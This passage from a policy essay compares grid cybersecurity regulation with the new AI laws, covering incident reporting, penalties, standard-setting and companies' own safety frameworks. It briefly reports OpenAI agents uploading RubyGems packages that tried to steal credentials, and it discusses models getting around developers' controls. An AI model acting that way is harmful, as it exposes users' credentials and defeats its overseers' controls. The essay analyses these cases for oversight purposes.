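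In August 2019, FERC and NERC staff proposed a compromise that would publish the violator's name, the standards violated and the size of the penalty but keep the technical details confidential. They abandoned it in September 2020. NERC now submits CIP penalties to FERC confidentially and no longer publishes even redacted versions. Attackers learn less as a result, but so do researchers who want to know whether fines work and utilities that could have taken warning from the violations.

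Another argument for secrecy, besides keeping information from attackers, is that publicity would discourage some utilities from reporting violations. The 2019 compromise might have worked better if it had applied only to serious violations, since NERC relies most on utilities to report the minor ones themselves.

### Reporting attacks on the grid

A violation report concerns a broken rule, while an incident report concerns an attack or failure that others may need to know about quickly. A utility can follow every rule and still suffer an attack. CIP-008, the incident standard, requires a utility to report a successful compromise within one hour of determining that it occurred, and an attempt by the end of the next day.

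All 22 of Sahin's participants said that the standards are unclear about which incidents to report. One pointed out that a utility sees hundreds or thousands of attempts to compromise its systems every day: "We could report a bunch of noises or we report nothing." Another asked whether a failed login, a scan of the network boundary or a rejected badge at a door should count. CIP-008 has each utility write its own criteria for an attempt, so one utility may report an event that another would not.

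When FERC ordered NERC to extend the rule to attempts in 2018, it noted that utilities had reported no incidents under the earlier, narrower standard in 2015 and 2016. In 2016 alone, the federal team that responded to attacks on industrial systems handled 59 incidents in the energy sector. Many of those probably involved oil and gas companies or office networks outside the rule, so the comparison doesn't prove that utilities hid anything. But it does show that reports under the standard were a poor measure of how often attackers were active.

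The one-hour deadline is also difficult because many utilities have nobody watching for attacks at night, and the people who find an attack want to stop it before they report it. The hour starts only when the utility determines that a compromise has occurred, so a cautious utility can also take its time reaching that conclusion.

Eight participants said distrust of the authorities discourages prompt reporting. Some feared what would happen after a report, and one thought utilities would be slower to report if the agency had nobody who could help fix the problem. Their fear is understandable because an attack often exposes a violation. If an intruder got in through a program that the utility should have patched, the incident report is also evidence against the utility. NERC's information-sharing centre has rules that separate it from NERC's enforcement staff, but a utility will rely on those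 rules only if it trusts them.

### How aviation protects people who report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

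The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. NASA took over the reports in 1976 because pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has technical expertise but no power to punish pilots. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report, and they send alerts about urgent hazards.

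A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record a violation if it learns of one from another source. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. These exceptions address the concern that immunity would let people be careless on purpose and then confess. Under a separate arrangement, the FAA may forgo a penalty against an airline that discloses a violation before the agency learns of it and then fixes the cause.

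Aviation operators must immediately report accidents, the most serious events, and an independent board investigates the causes without imposing penalties. Voluntary reports are useful mainly for discovering hazards that nobody was counting. They are a poor measure of how often mistakes happen, because a pilot who expects punishment has more reason to file one.

This would be harder to copy for AI companies, because there are so few of them that removing a name from a report may not hide who wrote it. A regulator could still keep the people who learn from reports separate from the people who punish.

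### Penalties and deadlines under the AI laws

AEI compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) and METR (2026) show that the enforcement provisions differ more. Latham & Watkins give the EU's maximum fine for failing to report an incident. The EU row below covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and its deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice.

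| Law | Maximum fine | Deadline for reporting an incident | Whistleblower protection | Main authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Risk staff who report catastrophic dangers; any employee who reports a breach of the law | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None in the Act; general state law applies | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services |
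| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar to California's, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Risk staff, plus anyone covered by the state's general whistleblower law | Attorney general; emergency management agency |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU whistleblowing directive | European AI Office |

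The fixed American fines are small compared with the revenue of a leading AI company. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, OpenAI would take in $1 million every 26 minutes.

Suppose a company of this size has promised to run a safety test before each launch, and the test would delay a new model by a week. If the model is expected to raise revenue by 5%, or $1 billion a year, a week's delay would cost about $19 million in sales. A $1 million fine would not deter the company from skipping the test, even if the state were certain to find out. A fine of 3% of revenue, or $600 million, would deter it as long as the chance of getting caught exceeded about 3%. Both fines are maximums, and Duke settled for far less than the maximum it faced. The example also assumes that sales lost during the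 delay never return, although many customers would buy a week later. These corrections would not close the 600-fold gap between the two fines.

California's lawmakers had considered larger penalties. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of computing power, according to ZwillGen, so fines would have grown as the industry spent more on computing.

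The company in the example would have other reasons to run the test. Breaking a published promise might lead to lawsuits, drive away business customers and strengthen the case for tougher laws. A company that expects to need regulators' goodwill for many years may care more about these consequences than about the fine.

### Who would find out

The chance of detection also varies with the duty. Anyone can check online whether a large developer has published its safety framework, but if it publishes the framework and then skips a test, perhaps only a few employees know. The same $1 million fine therefore deters failure to publish documents much better than failure to do the work, which leads to checkbox compliance.

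Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and quarterly summaries of risks from models that developers use internally. The office has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on implementing the law. Illinois will charge large developers fees to pay for administering its law, which should make enforcement funding less dependent on the state's annual finances. The European AI Office said in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, but that total included people who promote AI and fund research.

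Illinois's yearly audit should make broken promises easier to detect, though METR notes that it does not apply until January 2028. METR expects the auditor to check whether the developer followed its framework and published the required reports, not whether its models are safe, although law firms have called it a safety audit. The audit could catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but not one that had promised a weak test.

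The enforcement record was still short in December 2026. California's attorney general had been able to seek penalties for less than a year, and the European AI Office had gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August. New York and Illinois could not yet impose penalties because their laws would not take effect until January 2027. Grid regulators took far longer to bring an informative case, the $10 million fine, which came more than ten years after the CIP standards became mandatory.

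### Protecting insiders

Until outside audits are common, a regulator will probably learn of a skipped test from an employee. SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risk, who can sue for damages and legal fees if the company retaliates. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report a suspected breach of any law, including SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team is protected when reporting that the company lied about a test, but may not be when reporting a serious danger that doesn't involve a breach of the law.

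The final amendments to SB 53 removed whistleblower protections for contractors, which Winshell (2025) criticised in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that external auditors are excluded too. The people a company hires to look for problems therefore have less protection than its own staff if they find one.

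New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but the state's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap. It covers contractors, and it protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety as well as those who report a breach of the law. Illinois may have the broadest protections. Its general whistleblower law now covers good-faith disclosures of any violation of SB 315 without specifying who must receive them, so METR thinks it may protect an employee who goes to the press.

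### What counts as an AI incident

Like utilities, AI developers face uncertainty about definitions. The July hack of Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover, is one example. OpenAI reported the hack to the European AI Office, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to do so was far from clear. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written for AI systems with a particular use, and it covers harms such as death, disrupted infrastructure and damage to property, where "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding.

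In May 2026, OpenAI's agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this earlier incident to the AI Office. The Institute suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, because it applies mainly to models on the EU market.

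California's reports can also lack detail. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a developer need only give a "short and plain" description of the incident and state when it happened, why it had to be reported and whether the model was in internal use. SB 53 doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a follow-up. The EU's code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. A quick first notice followed by a fuller report seems better than a report rushed out within an hour or a single short report after 15 days.

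The Institute identifies a weakness in California's quarterly summaries that Ladendorff's specialist would have recognised. Developers submit whatever risk assessments they chose to carry out, so a developer that looks for risks less thoroughly has less to disclose. The Institute's remedy would, among other things, require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. They would also have to report some events even if they caused no harm, including a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself and any case in which a model gets around its developer's controls.

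Events like these are easier to recognise than a "materially increased catastrophic risk", the phrase SB 53 uses for cases of deception by a model. But a company that runs millions of automated tests might see models get around minor controls every day, and its reports could fill up with trivial incidents. The state would need a threshold based on something observable, such as whether the model reached a computer outside the company.

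Clearer definitions would do little to make a company report incidents if it fears the consequences. The Commission has stated that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the AI Office could still investigate what the report describes, so the company would not have immunity. The Institute suggests a safe harbour like aviation's, or a milder version in which the AI Office treats companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. If regulators adopt either, they should exclude deliberate violations, as the FAA does, and keep the penalty for concealing an incident well above the penalty for whatever caused it.

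## Who writes the rules and how fast they change

Utilities care a great deal about the wording of the CIP standards because a fine can depend on a single word. They also have a large influence on that wording, since people from the industry draft the standards and vote on them.

### How NERC writes a standard

*Potential Options for Transforming the Reliability Standards Development Framework* (2025), by a task force that NERC set up to reform the process, describes the current steps, which are outlined below.

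1. Anyone may request a new or changed standard. A standards committee can accept the request, reject it or return it for more work. Accepted requests go out for 30 days of public comment.
2. The committee appoints a drafting team, made up mostly of volunteers with full-time jobs elsewhere.
3. The team publishes a draft for at least 45 days. Companies and others who have signed up for the ballot vote in the last ten.
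4. If the draft fails, the team answers the comments, revises the text and holds another ballot, as many times as it takes.
5. NERC's board adopts the standard.
6. FERC approves the standard or sends it back, but it can't write the text itself.

A ballot is valid if 75% of those who signed up respond, and a draft needs two-thirds of a weighted vote to pass. NERC sorts voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and small electricity users, and gives equal weight to every segment with at least ten voters. Suppose 90 of 100 transmission owners approve a draft, while four smaller segments of ten voters each split five to five. Although 110 of the 140 voters (79%) approve, the average across the five segments is only 58%, so the draft fails.

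The weighting stops the largest group from outvoting everyone else. However, a company can vote in every segment it qualifies for, so a utility that owns power lines, power plants and a retail business may have three votes. Some respondents to the task force's survey complained that this lets large utilities dominate ballots.

### Where a draft can lose strength

Half of the 22 professionals whom Sahin and colleagues interviewed had helped draft standards. Seven participants said relying on volunteers slows the work, since a team of 20 has to find a date when enough members are free. Six doubted that the teams had the right expertise. One, who had considered joining a team but decided against it, said utilities often send the people they can most easily spare.

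Six also wanted more people from utilities on the teams. One had served on the team for virtualisation, which means running several simulated computers on one machine, and recalled that most of its members were vendors. Vendors know the technology well, but they may sell the products that a new rule would make utilities buy.

Small utilities have the opposite interest. One drafter had seen their representatives join teams "just to make sure that lows [low-impact systems] do not get included". Their worry about cost is legitimate. They have not always prevailed, however, and FERC (2026) has since approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens the protection of low-impact systems.

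Fear of penalties makes agreement harder. One drafter described technical experts settling on a text, "and then you got a lawyer arguing over a single word." The task force had the same problem on a larger scale, with drafts repeatedly failing because voters judged each one by what an auditor might do with it. This probably favours requirements that are easy to document, because a company can be sure of proving it has met them.

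An industry draft can also loosen a rule while removing paperwork. Some CIP requirements applied only "where technically feasible". According to Troutman Energy Report, this wording let utilities seek exceptions when compliance would force them to retire equipment early or replace it at great cost. NERC considered the exceptions process an administrative burden and proposed "per system capability" instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025) reports FERC's concern that utilities would then grant themselves exceptions without reporting them. Both concerns were reasonable, since the forms were a burden but were also how the regulator learned which equipment lacked the protection.

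### Expertise, consent and capture

*Regulating Cybersecurity* (Ellis, 2014) describes this as an unusual model that puts industry, rather than federal regulators, at the centre of both designing and enforcing the rules. The model's defenders cite industry expertise. One of Sahin's drafters said the long process helps catch unforeseen harm, such as the loss of black-start units.

Letting an industry draft its own rules also wins its consent. Nobody protested when NERC asked FERC to approve its latest standards on physical security and network monitoring. Regulators avoid years in court when the industry consents, and utilities are more likely to carry out a rule they helped write. But a rule that required very little of utilities would also go unopposed.

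The case against self-regulation is that the industry may capture the process, so that the rules serve companies and not the public. Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that self-regulation works when an industry has the expertise, has reasons to police itself and wants roughly what the public wants. Utilities once came close to meeting these conditions. As regulated monopolies, they could recover the cost of reliability from customers, plus a profit. They also had reason to watch neighbouring utilities, whose failures could spread to them. Competition among power producers, which began in the 1990s, weakened both incentives and made it harder to know whom to blame for a blackout.

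Macey and colleagues write mainly about renewable energy and extreme weather, where they think NERC favours established kinds of power plant. Their reasoning only partly applies to cybersecurity. A utility wants to keep intruders out of its own equipment, but it bears only a fraction of the losses if an attack on it blacks out a whole region, so it tends to want less protection than the public does.

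It can be hard to tell regulatory capture from good advice. In 2024, FERC proposed requiring utilities to check the information their suppliers give them, which often consists of the supplier's own answers to a questionnaire. NERC and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supported the idea. AWS suggested relying on existing third-party certificates, which would suit a large supplier that already holds them. Public power utilities and trade associations objected that checking would cost too much, that they had little power over suppliers and that nobody could say what would satisfy an auditor. FERC held a workshop, where most speakers opposed a mandatory check, and then dropped the proposal, according to its *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards Revisions* (2025).

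The duty to "validate" a questionnaire was dropped, as the industry wanted. The industry had made a good point about auditors, and the duty could easily have produced a second questionnaire. But without it, utilities can still base a supplier's risk assessment on answers that nobody has checked.

### When FERC orders a standard

FERC can shorten the drafting by ordering a standard and setting a deadline. In January 2023 it told NERC to require monitoring of traffic inside utilities' networks. Eight of Sahin's participants pointed out that the resulting standard, CIP-015, took about a year to draft. One of them worried that people did not yet understand how much work the standard would involve.

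The rest took much longer. NERC's *FERC Orders/Rules 2025* (2025) dates FERC's approval to June 2025. According to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026), the duties begin in October 2028 with the most important systems and control centres, and a revised version extends them in stages until October 2031. The last duties will therefore apply almost nine years after FERC's original order. Some of this delay is hard to avoid, because utilities have to budget for new equipment and install it on systems they can rarely shut down.

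NERC's board can also finish a standard itself when the ballots fail. It didn't use this power for more than a decade, then used it twice in 2024, for standards on cold weather and on the electronics that connect solar, wind and battery plants to the grid. The task force took this as a sign that the normal process was no longer working. It also reported that membership of the ballot body fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024.

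In February 2026 the board accepted the task force's plan for faster drafting. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, lists a twice-yearly review of priorities, pools of experts, simpler ballots and a quicker route for urgent projects. The task force had also suggested having AI write first drafts for experts to revise. That might save the volunteers some time, but it would not settle the arguments about cost and wording that make ballots fail, or shorten the years allowed for installation.

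### A supply-chain rule with few details

Many critics of CIP want to replace prescriptive rules with outcome-based ones. A rule that sets a goal should go out of date more slowly than one that requires eight-character passwords, and companies can't satisfy it by following steps that no longer help.

Sahin and colleagues classify CIP-013, the rule on suppliers, as outcome-based, but it is a management-based rule because it requires only a plan. It took effect in October 2020, and according to the interviews, utilities struggled with its lack of detail.

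FERC concluded in September 2025 that this lack of detail could leave the plans too weak to identify supply-chain risks and respond to them. One gap was that CIP-013 did not require a utility to reassess a vendor before installing equipment it had bought earlier. A utility might assess a maker of network switches in 2021, buy the switches as spares and install them in 2025 without checking whether a hostile company had bought the manufacturer in the meantime.

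FERC ordered NERC to set a maximum time between assessing equipment and installing it, and to require periodic reviews of existing suppliers. Most commenters wanted utilities to choose their own triggers for a review, such as a change of ownership or a security breach. FERC agreed that reviews prompted by such events would probably find more risks than scheduled ones. It kept the time limit for cases where none of a utility's triggers occurred, and let NERC decide its length. NERC has until March 2027 to submit the new text.

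The order requires much less once a review finds a problem with a supplier under contract. The utility has to respond as its own plan directs, which at a minimum means documenting and tracking the risk. A utility could therefore discover that a supplier had become dangerous, do nothing but record this every year, and still comply fully. FERC had reasons not to require more, since breaking a contract can be expensive and there may be no other supplier. But the order allows records that would look the same whether or not the risk had fallen.

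### From an open standard to a specific one

CIP-014, on physical security, has gone further in the same direction. In April 2013, gunmen fired on a substation at Metcalf in California and disabled 17 transformers. The following March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard, and NERC met the deadline. The standard required owners of important substations to work out which ones could cause widespread failures if attackers disabled them, assess the threats to those sites and write a security plan. It left owners a lot of freedom in how to do each.

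The weakness of this approach became more obvious after attackers shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022 and cut off power to about 42,000 customers. FERC ordered NERC to review the standard. Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026) reports that NERC found utilities carried out the risk assessment inconsistently, and not always as rigorously as expected for other planning studies. NERC attributed the inconsistency to wording in the requirement that was not specific enough.

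The new version, CIP-014-4, has ten requirements instead of six. Owners must document their method, simulate how the grid would behave in the moments after losing a substation, and account for other substations within 1,500 feet. The drafting team had hoped to finish by the end of 2024 but needed four drafts. The final ballot closed in June 2026 with 80% of the weighted vote in favour. FERC approved the standard on 10 September 2026, and it takes effect in October 2028.

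NERC made the analysis more specific but did not set a minimum level of protection, so an owner may now have a much better study of its substations without protecting them any better. NERC had rejected a minimum in 2023, arguing that a fixed baseline would not stop a sophisticated or coordinated attack. That is true, but a baseline that stops only unsophisticated attackers is still useful. NERC also did not change the criteria for which sites the standard covers.

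### Outcomes that nobody can measure

Pipeline cybersecurity rules went the other way, from detailed to flexible. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its 5,500-mile fuel pipeline for nearly a week. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, then issued the industry's first mandatory cybersecurity rules. A July 2021 directive required operators to reset every password by fixed dates and install all patches within 30 days of release. Operators said this was impossible on equipment that has to keep running. The TSA revised the directive in July 2022, and the government and industry praised the new version as "performance-based", another term for outcome-based.

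Dempsey (2022), in *Cybersecurity Regulation*, objects that a rule isn't performance-based if nobody can measure the performance. He compares the directive with the US rule for child-resistant medicine caps, which requires that at least 85% of 200 children aged 42 to 51 months fail to open the container within five minutes. The rule leaves the design of the cap to the manufacturer. A comparable cybersecurity rule would have to require something like "prevent unauthorized access by 85 percent of attackers", which no regulator is prepared to write. The revised directive instead requires operators to reduce the risk from unpatched systems, without specifying by how much.

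The remaining requirement is mostly to have policies and procedures. Dempsey warns that checking compliance with such a requirement can easily become a matter of confirming that the policy exists, regardless of how good it is or whether anyone follows it. A company that moves from a prescriptive rule to this kind of requirement may therefore swap one checkbox for another, possibly one that is easier to tick.

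The revised directive was still an improvement in places. Operators must prioritize patches for flaws on a government list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This addresses the utilities' complaint that CIP-007 applies the same deadline to every patch. It also lets an inspector check whether flaws are still open against a list the company did not write.

Even a rule that requires a measurable outcome can fail if companies learn how the regulator measures it. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them.

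Dempsey proposes choosing the kind of rule to suit each problem, as US regulators do for the physical safety of pipelines. Corrosion is common and well understood, so regulators prescribe a particular treatment, a low-voltage current that protects the steel. Excess pressure is measurable, so they set a limit by formula and let the designer choose the steel. The risk that someone will dig into the pipe varies by location, so each operator writes its own prevention programme. The CIP evidence supports this approach better than a general move to outcome-based rules. CIP-013 and CIP-014 both let companies choose the method when nobody could measure the result, and in both cases FERC or NERC later wanted more detail.

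### A choice of rules for cloud systems

NERC is considering letting utilities choose between two sets of rules. The existing standards are designed for computers that the utility owns, so they are hard to apply to cloud services, which run on machines owned by companies like Amazon or Microsoft. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of standards. For each system, a utility would follow either the existing standard or its 100-series counterpart, which would set a security objective and let the utility choose the controls. NERC was aiming to finish by the end of 2027, though the proposal was still at an early stage in April 2026.

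Like the compromise Sahin and colleagues proposed, this could suit both small and large utilities, and it would let them use modern technology without waiting for a rule to mention it. But utilities may choose whichever version is easier to pass for each system. Much of the evidence about a cloud system would also come from the provider, so a utility could prove it had met the objective only if its contract required the provider to keep and share records. Many small utilities will have little power to negotiate such terms.

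### Who writes Europe's AI rules

The EU AI Act states the duties for high-risk systems in general terms, requiring, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Official technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards much as NERC does, through committees of volunteers who work by consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the two bodies' AI committee came from companies or consultancies.

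The European Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the final vote on standards that had passed an earlier vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, several months after the high-risk duties were due to start.

The Commission proposed postponing the duties instead, partly because companies would otherwise have had to comply without the standards. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a delay of 12 to 16 months as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are largely cosmetic and only buy time. People who think the duties are about right have a different reason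 to object, because the postponement penalised companies that had prepared on schedule and gave the others grounds to expect another delay.

Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups that wrote the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. Nearly 1,000 participants commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025, about ten weeks late. Companies had no vote, so the code avoided the step at which NERC's standards most often stall.

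The model developers had better access than others, because the chairs held separate workshops with them. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that civil society groups had far fewer chances to be heard. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks companies had to assess to those they only had to consider. Critics blamed lobbying, although some of the experts may have wanted to concentrate on catastrophes.

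Companies could also refuse to sign the code. Meta did, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. But the drafters still had to write a code that companies would accept, even though companies had no vote on it.

### How the speeds compare

One of Sahin's participants estimated that a CIP standard takes two to four years to come into force. Several recent rules have taken longer, as this table shows.

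| Rule | Starting point | First duties apply | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, and the duties it supports | Drafting began, September 2024 | August 2025 | 10 months |
| SB 53 (California) | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| CIP-014, first version | FERC's order, March 2014 | October 2015 | 1 year 7 months |
| CIP-013 | FERC's order, July 2016 | October 2020 | 4 years 2 months |
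| CIP-015 | FERC's order, January 2023 | October 2028 | 5 years 8 months |
| CIP-014-4 | FERC's order for a review, December 2022 | October 2028 | 5 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |

The three quickest rules all leave much of the content to the companies, which is probably one reason they were quick. NERC met the 90-day deadline for the first CIP-014 partly by not specifying how to do the risk assessment, and it is adding those details more than a decade later.

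AI changes much faster than the grid. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that AI "time horizons" were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. At that rate, time horizons would double almost seven times, multiplying by about 100, before a standard that takes two years came into force, and about 13 times before one that takes four years did. METR put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, so two years of growth at this pace would bring them to more than a year of a person's full-time work.

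Nobody knows whether the pace will last that long, and METR's tasks are mostly about software. But even at half the speed, a two-year standard would span more than three doublings, so its drafters would be writing for models that can handle tasks about ten times as long as the models they had tested could.

Some rules would hold up better than others as models become more powerful. Duties to report serious incidents within 15 days and to give outside evaluators access make as much sense for a powerful model as for a weak one. A rule that names a particular test or safeguard can become useless before it takes effect, and companies would then keep running the test just to satisfy the auditor. The EU AI Act has already had this problem on a larger scale. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them during negotiations.

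FERC's changes to CIP-013 suggest one way to handle this. The law could set when a company must reassess a risk and let a faster-moving body choose the tests. For AI, changes in the model would be a better trigger than the calendar. At METR's rate, three doublings would occur between yearly reviews. A rule requiring new tests whenever a developer substantially increased a model's capabilities would keep pace without being amended. The developer would have an interest in calling each increase insubstantial, so the rule would also need a measure of capability that the developer doesn't control.

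## Frameworks that companies write for themselves

A company that writes its own safety rules can change them in a week, without a drafting team or a ballot. It can also get around them without breaking them. Suppose an AI company promises to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous. It may never have to pause if it leaves "too dangerous" undefined, makes an exception for when a rival is ahead, rewrites the promise shortly before the dangerous model arrives, or gives the decision to a committee with no power to stop anything. A voluntary framework permits all of this, and the company may have a decent reason, because nobody knows in advance which thresholds will be right.

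### Who uses the NIST framework

The NIST AI RMF divides its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) into 72 outcomes. These include training the people responsible for AI risks, estimating how likely and serious each system's possible harms are, testing regularly for bias and security holes, and keeping a way to switch the system off. NIST sets no pass mark, and organisations can choose the outcomes that suit them.

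It is hard to say how many organisations do this, because users don't have to register with NIST and researchers mostly rely on what companies tell them. A company that has copied the framework's headings into a policy and changed nothing else can truthfully say in a survey that it uses the framework. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) cite a 2025 article on mid-sized companies as evidence of a gap between knowing the framework and adopting it, and use simulated managers to look for a cause.

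### A stress test without people

Simons and Broniatowski gave the framework to GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, and had it play four people at a lender: a top executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the person who runs an AI system. Each had to deal with three problems, which were a refused loan with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, and staff who had come to rely too much on the AI. The AI was either a conventional model that scores applicants' risk or an assistant, built on a language model, that helps the staff who decide on loans. GPT-5.5 answered each of the 24 combinations five times, and a language model scored the 120 answers.

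Every answer got full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into suitable tasks. The scorer judged that 57 answers would improve how the organisation governed its AI, which in practice meant that the work reached someone with the authority to act. All 30 of the top executive's answers met this standard, compared with six of the middle manager's and three of the system owner's. Only 22 answers (18%) described a concrete way to reduce the risk, including 17 of the 60 about the scoring model and five of the 60 about the assistant. None of the 20 answers about over-reliance on the assistant did so.

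Simons and Broniatowski conclude that the people who see a problem first often can't stop the system, while those who can stop it are further from the details. That sounds plausible for a real lender, but the scores are for text that GPT-5.5 wrote, and "reduced risk" means only that the scorer found the described mechanism convincing. Part of the result follows from the design, because the scorer gave full marks only to work that reached someone with authority, and a top executive has authority by definition. Every simulated manager had the framework, so the test can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Simons and Broniatowski describe the scoring as diagnostic and want to repeat the test with real teams.

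The perfect marks for turning the framework into tasks depend less on how real lenders behave. They suggest that any company can now use a language model to write a tailored set of NIST tasks in minutes, whether or not it intends to carry them out. Simons and Broniatowski point out that meetings, dashboards and policies are the easiest parts of the framework to adopt. A company can appear to have adopted it without taking harder steps, such as restricting how staff use a system or delaying its launch.

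### Legal protection for following the framework

Some states give companies a legal reason to adopt a risk management framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems built to encourage self-harm. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's first AI law, since replaced, offered a similar defence. Both resemble a 2018 Ohio law that protects companies from some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a framework such as NIST's.

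A company that wants this protection needs evidence that will persuade a court. Because the framework has 72 outcomes and no pass mark, the company has a lot of freedom to choose that evidence, and its lawyers will probably prefer whatever is easiest to document. The employers Lauren Edelman studied similarly used their equal-opportunity offices as evidence of compliance.

The Texas law is better designed than that comparison suggests, because good paperwork protects a company only if it also found the violation itself. If it found the violation through testing or outside feedback, it can use the defence without following NIST at all. A company in Texas therefore has a reason to look for its own failings, unlike the utility that cancelled its security exercise. Courts have had little time to decide what "substantially complies" means.

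### What twelve companies promised

Frontier safety frameworks deal with more specific dangers than the NIST framework does, but many of their promises are just as loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and close to 100% if it makes a firm, detailed commitment.

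| Company | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

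The low scores partly reflect the ambitious standard that Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose. The last row is more damaging because it shows that a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where AI companies could borrow methods that banks have used for decades. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and eight scored zero for having a senior risk officer.

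All 12 frameworks scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without stating what would count as either. Ten scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to release a model, but its own executives usually make the final decision.

These scores are for documents, so a company can beat one that does more to manage risk just by promising more. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. SaferAI, which produced the study, discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Six other companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but had not done so.

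### How three promises changed

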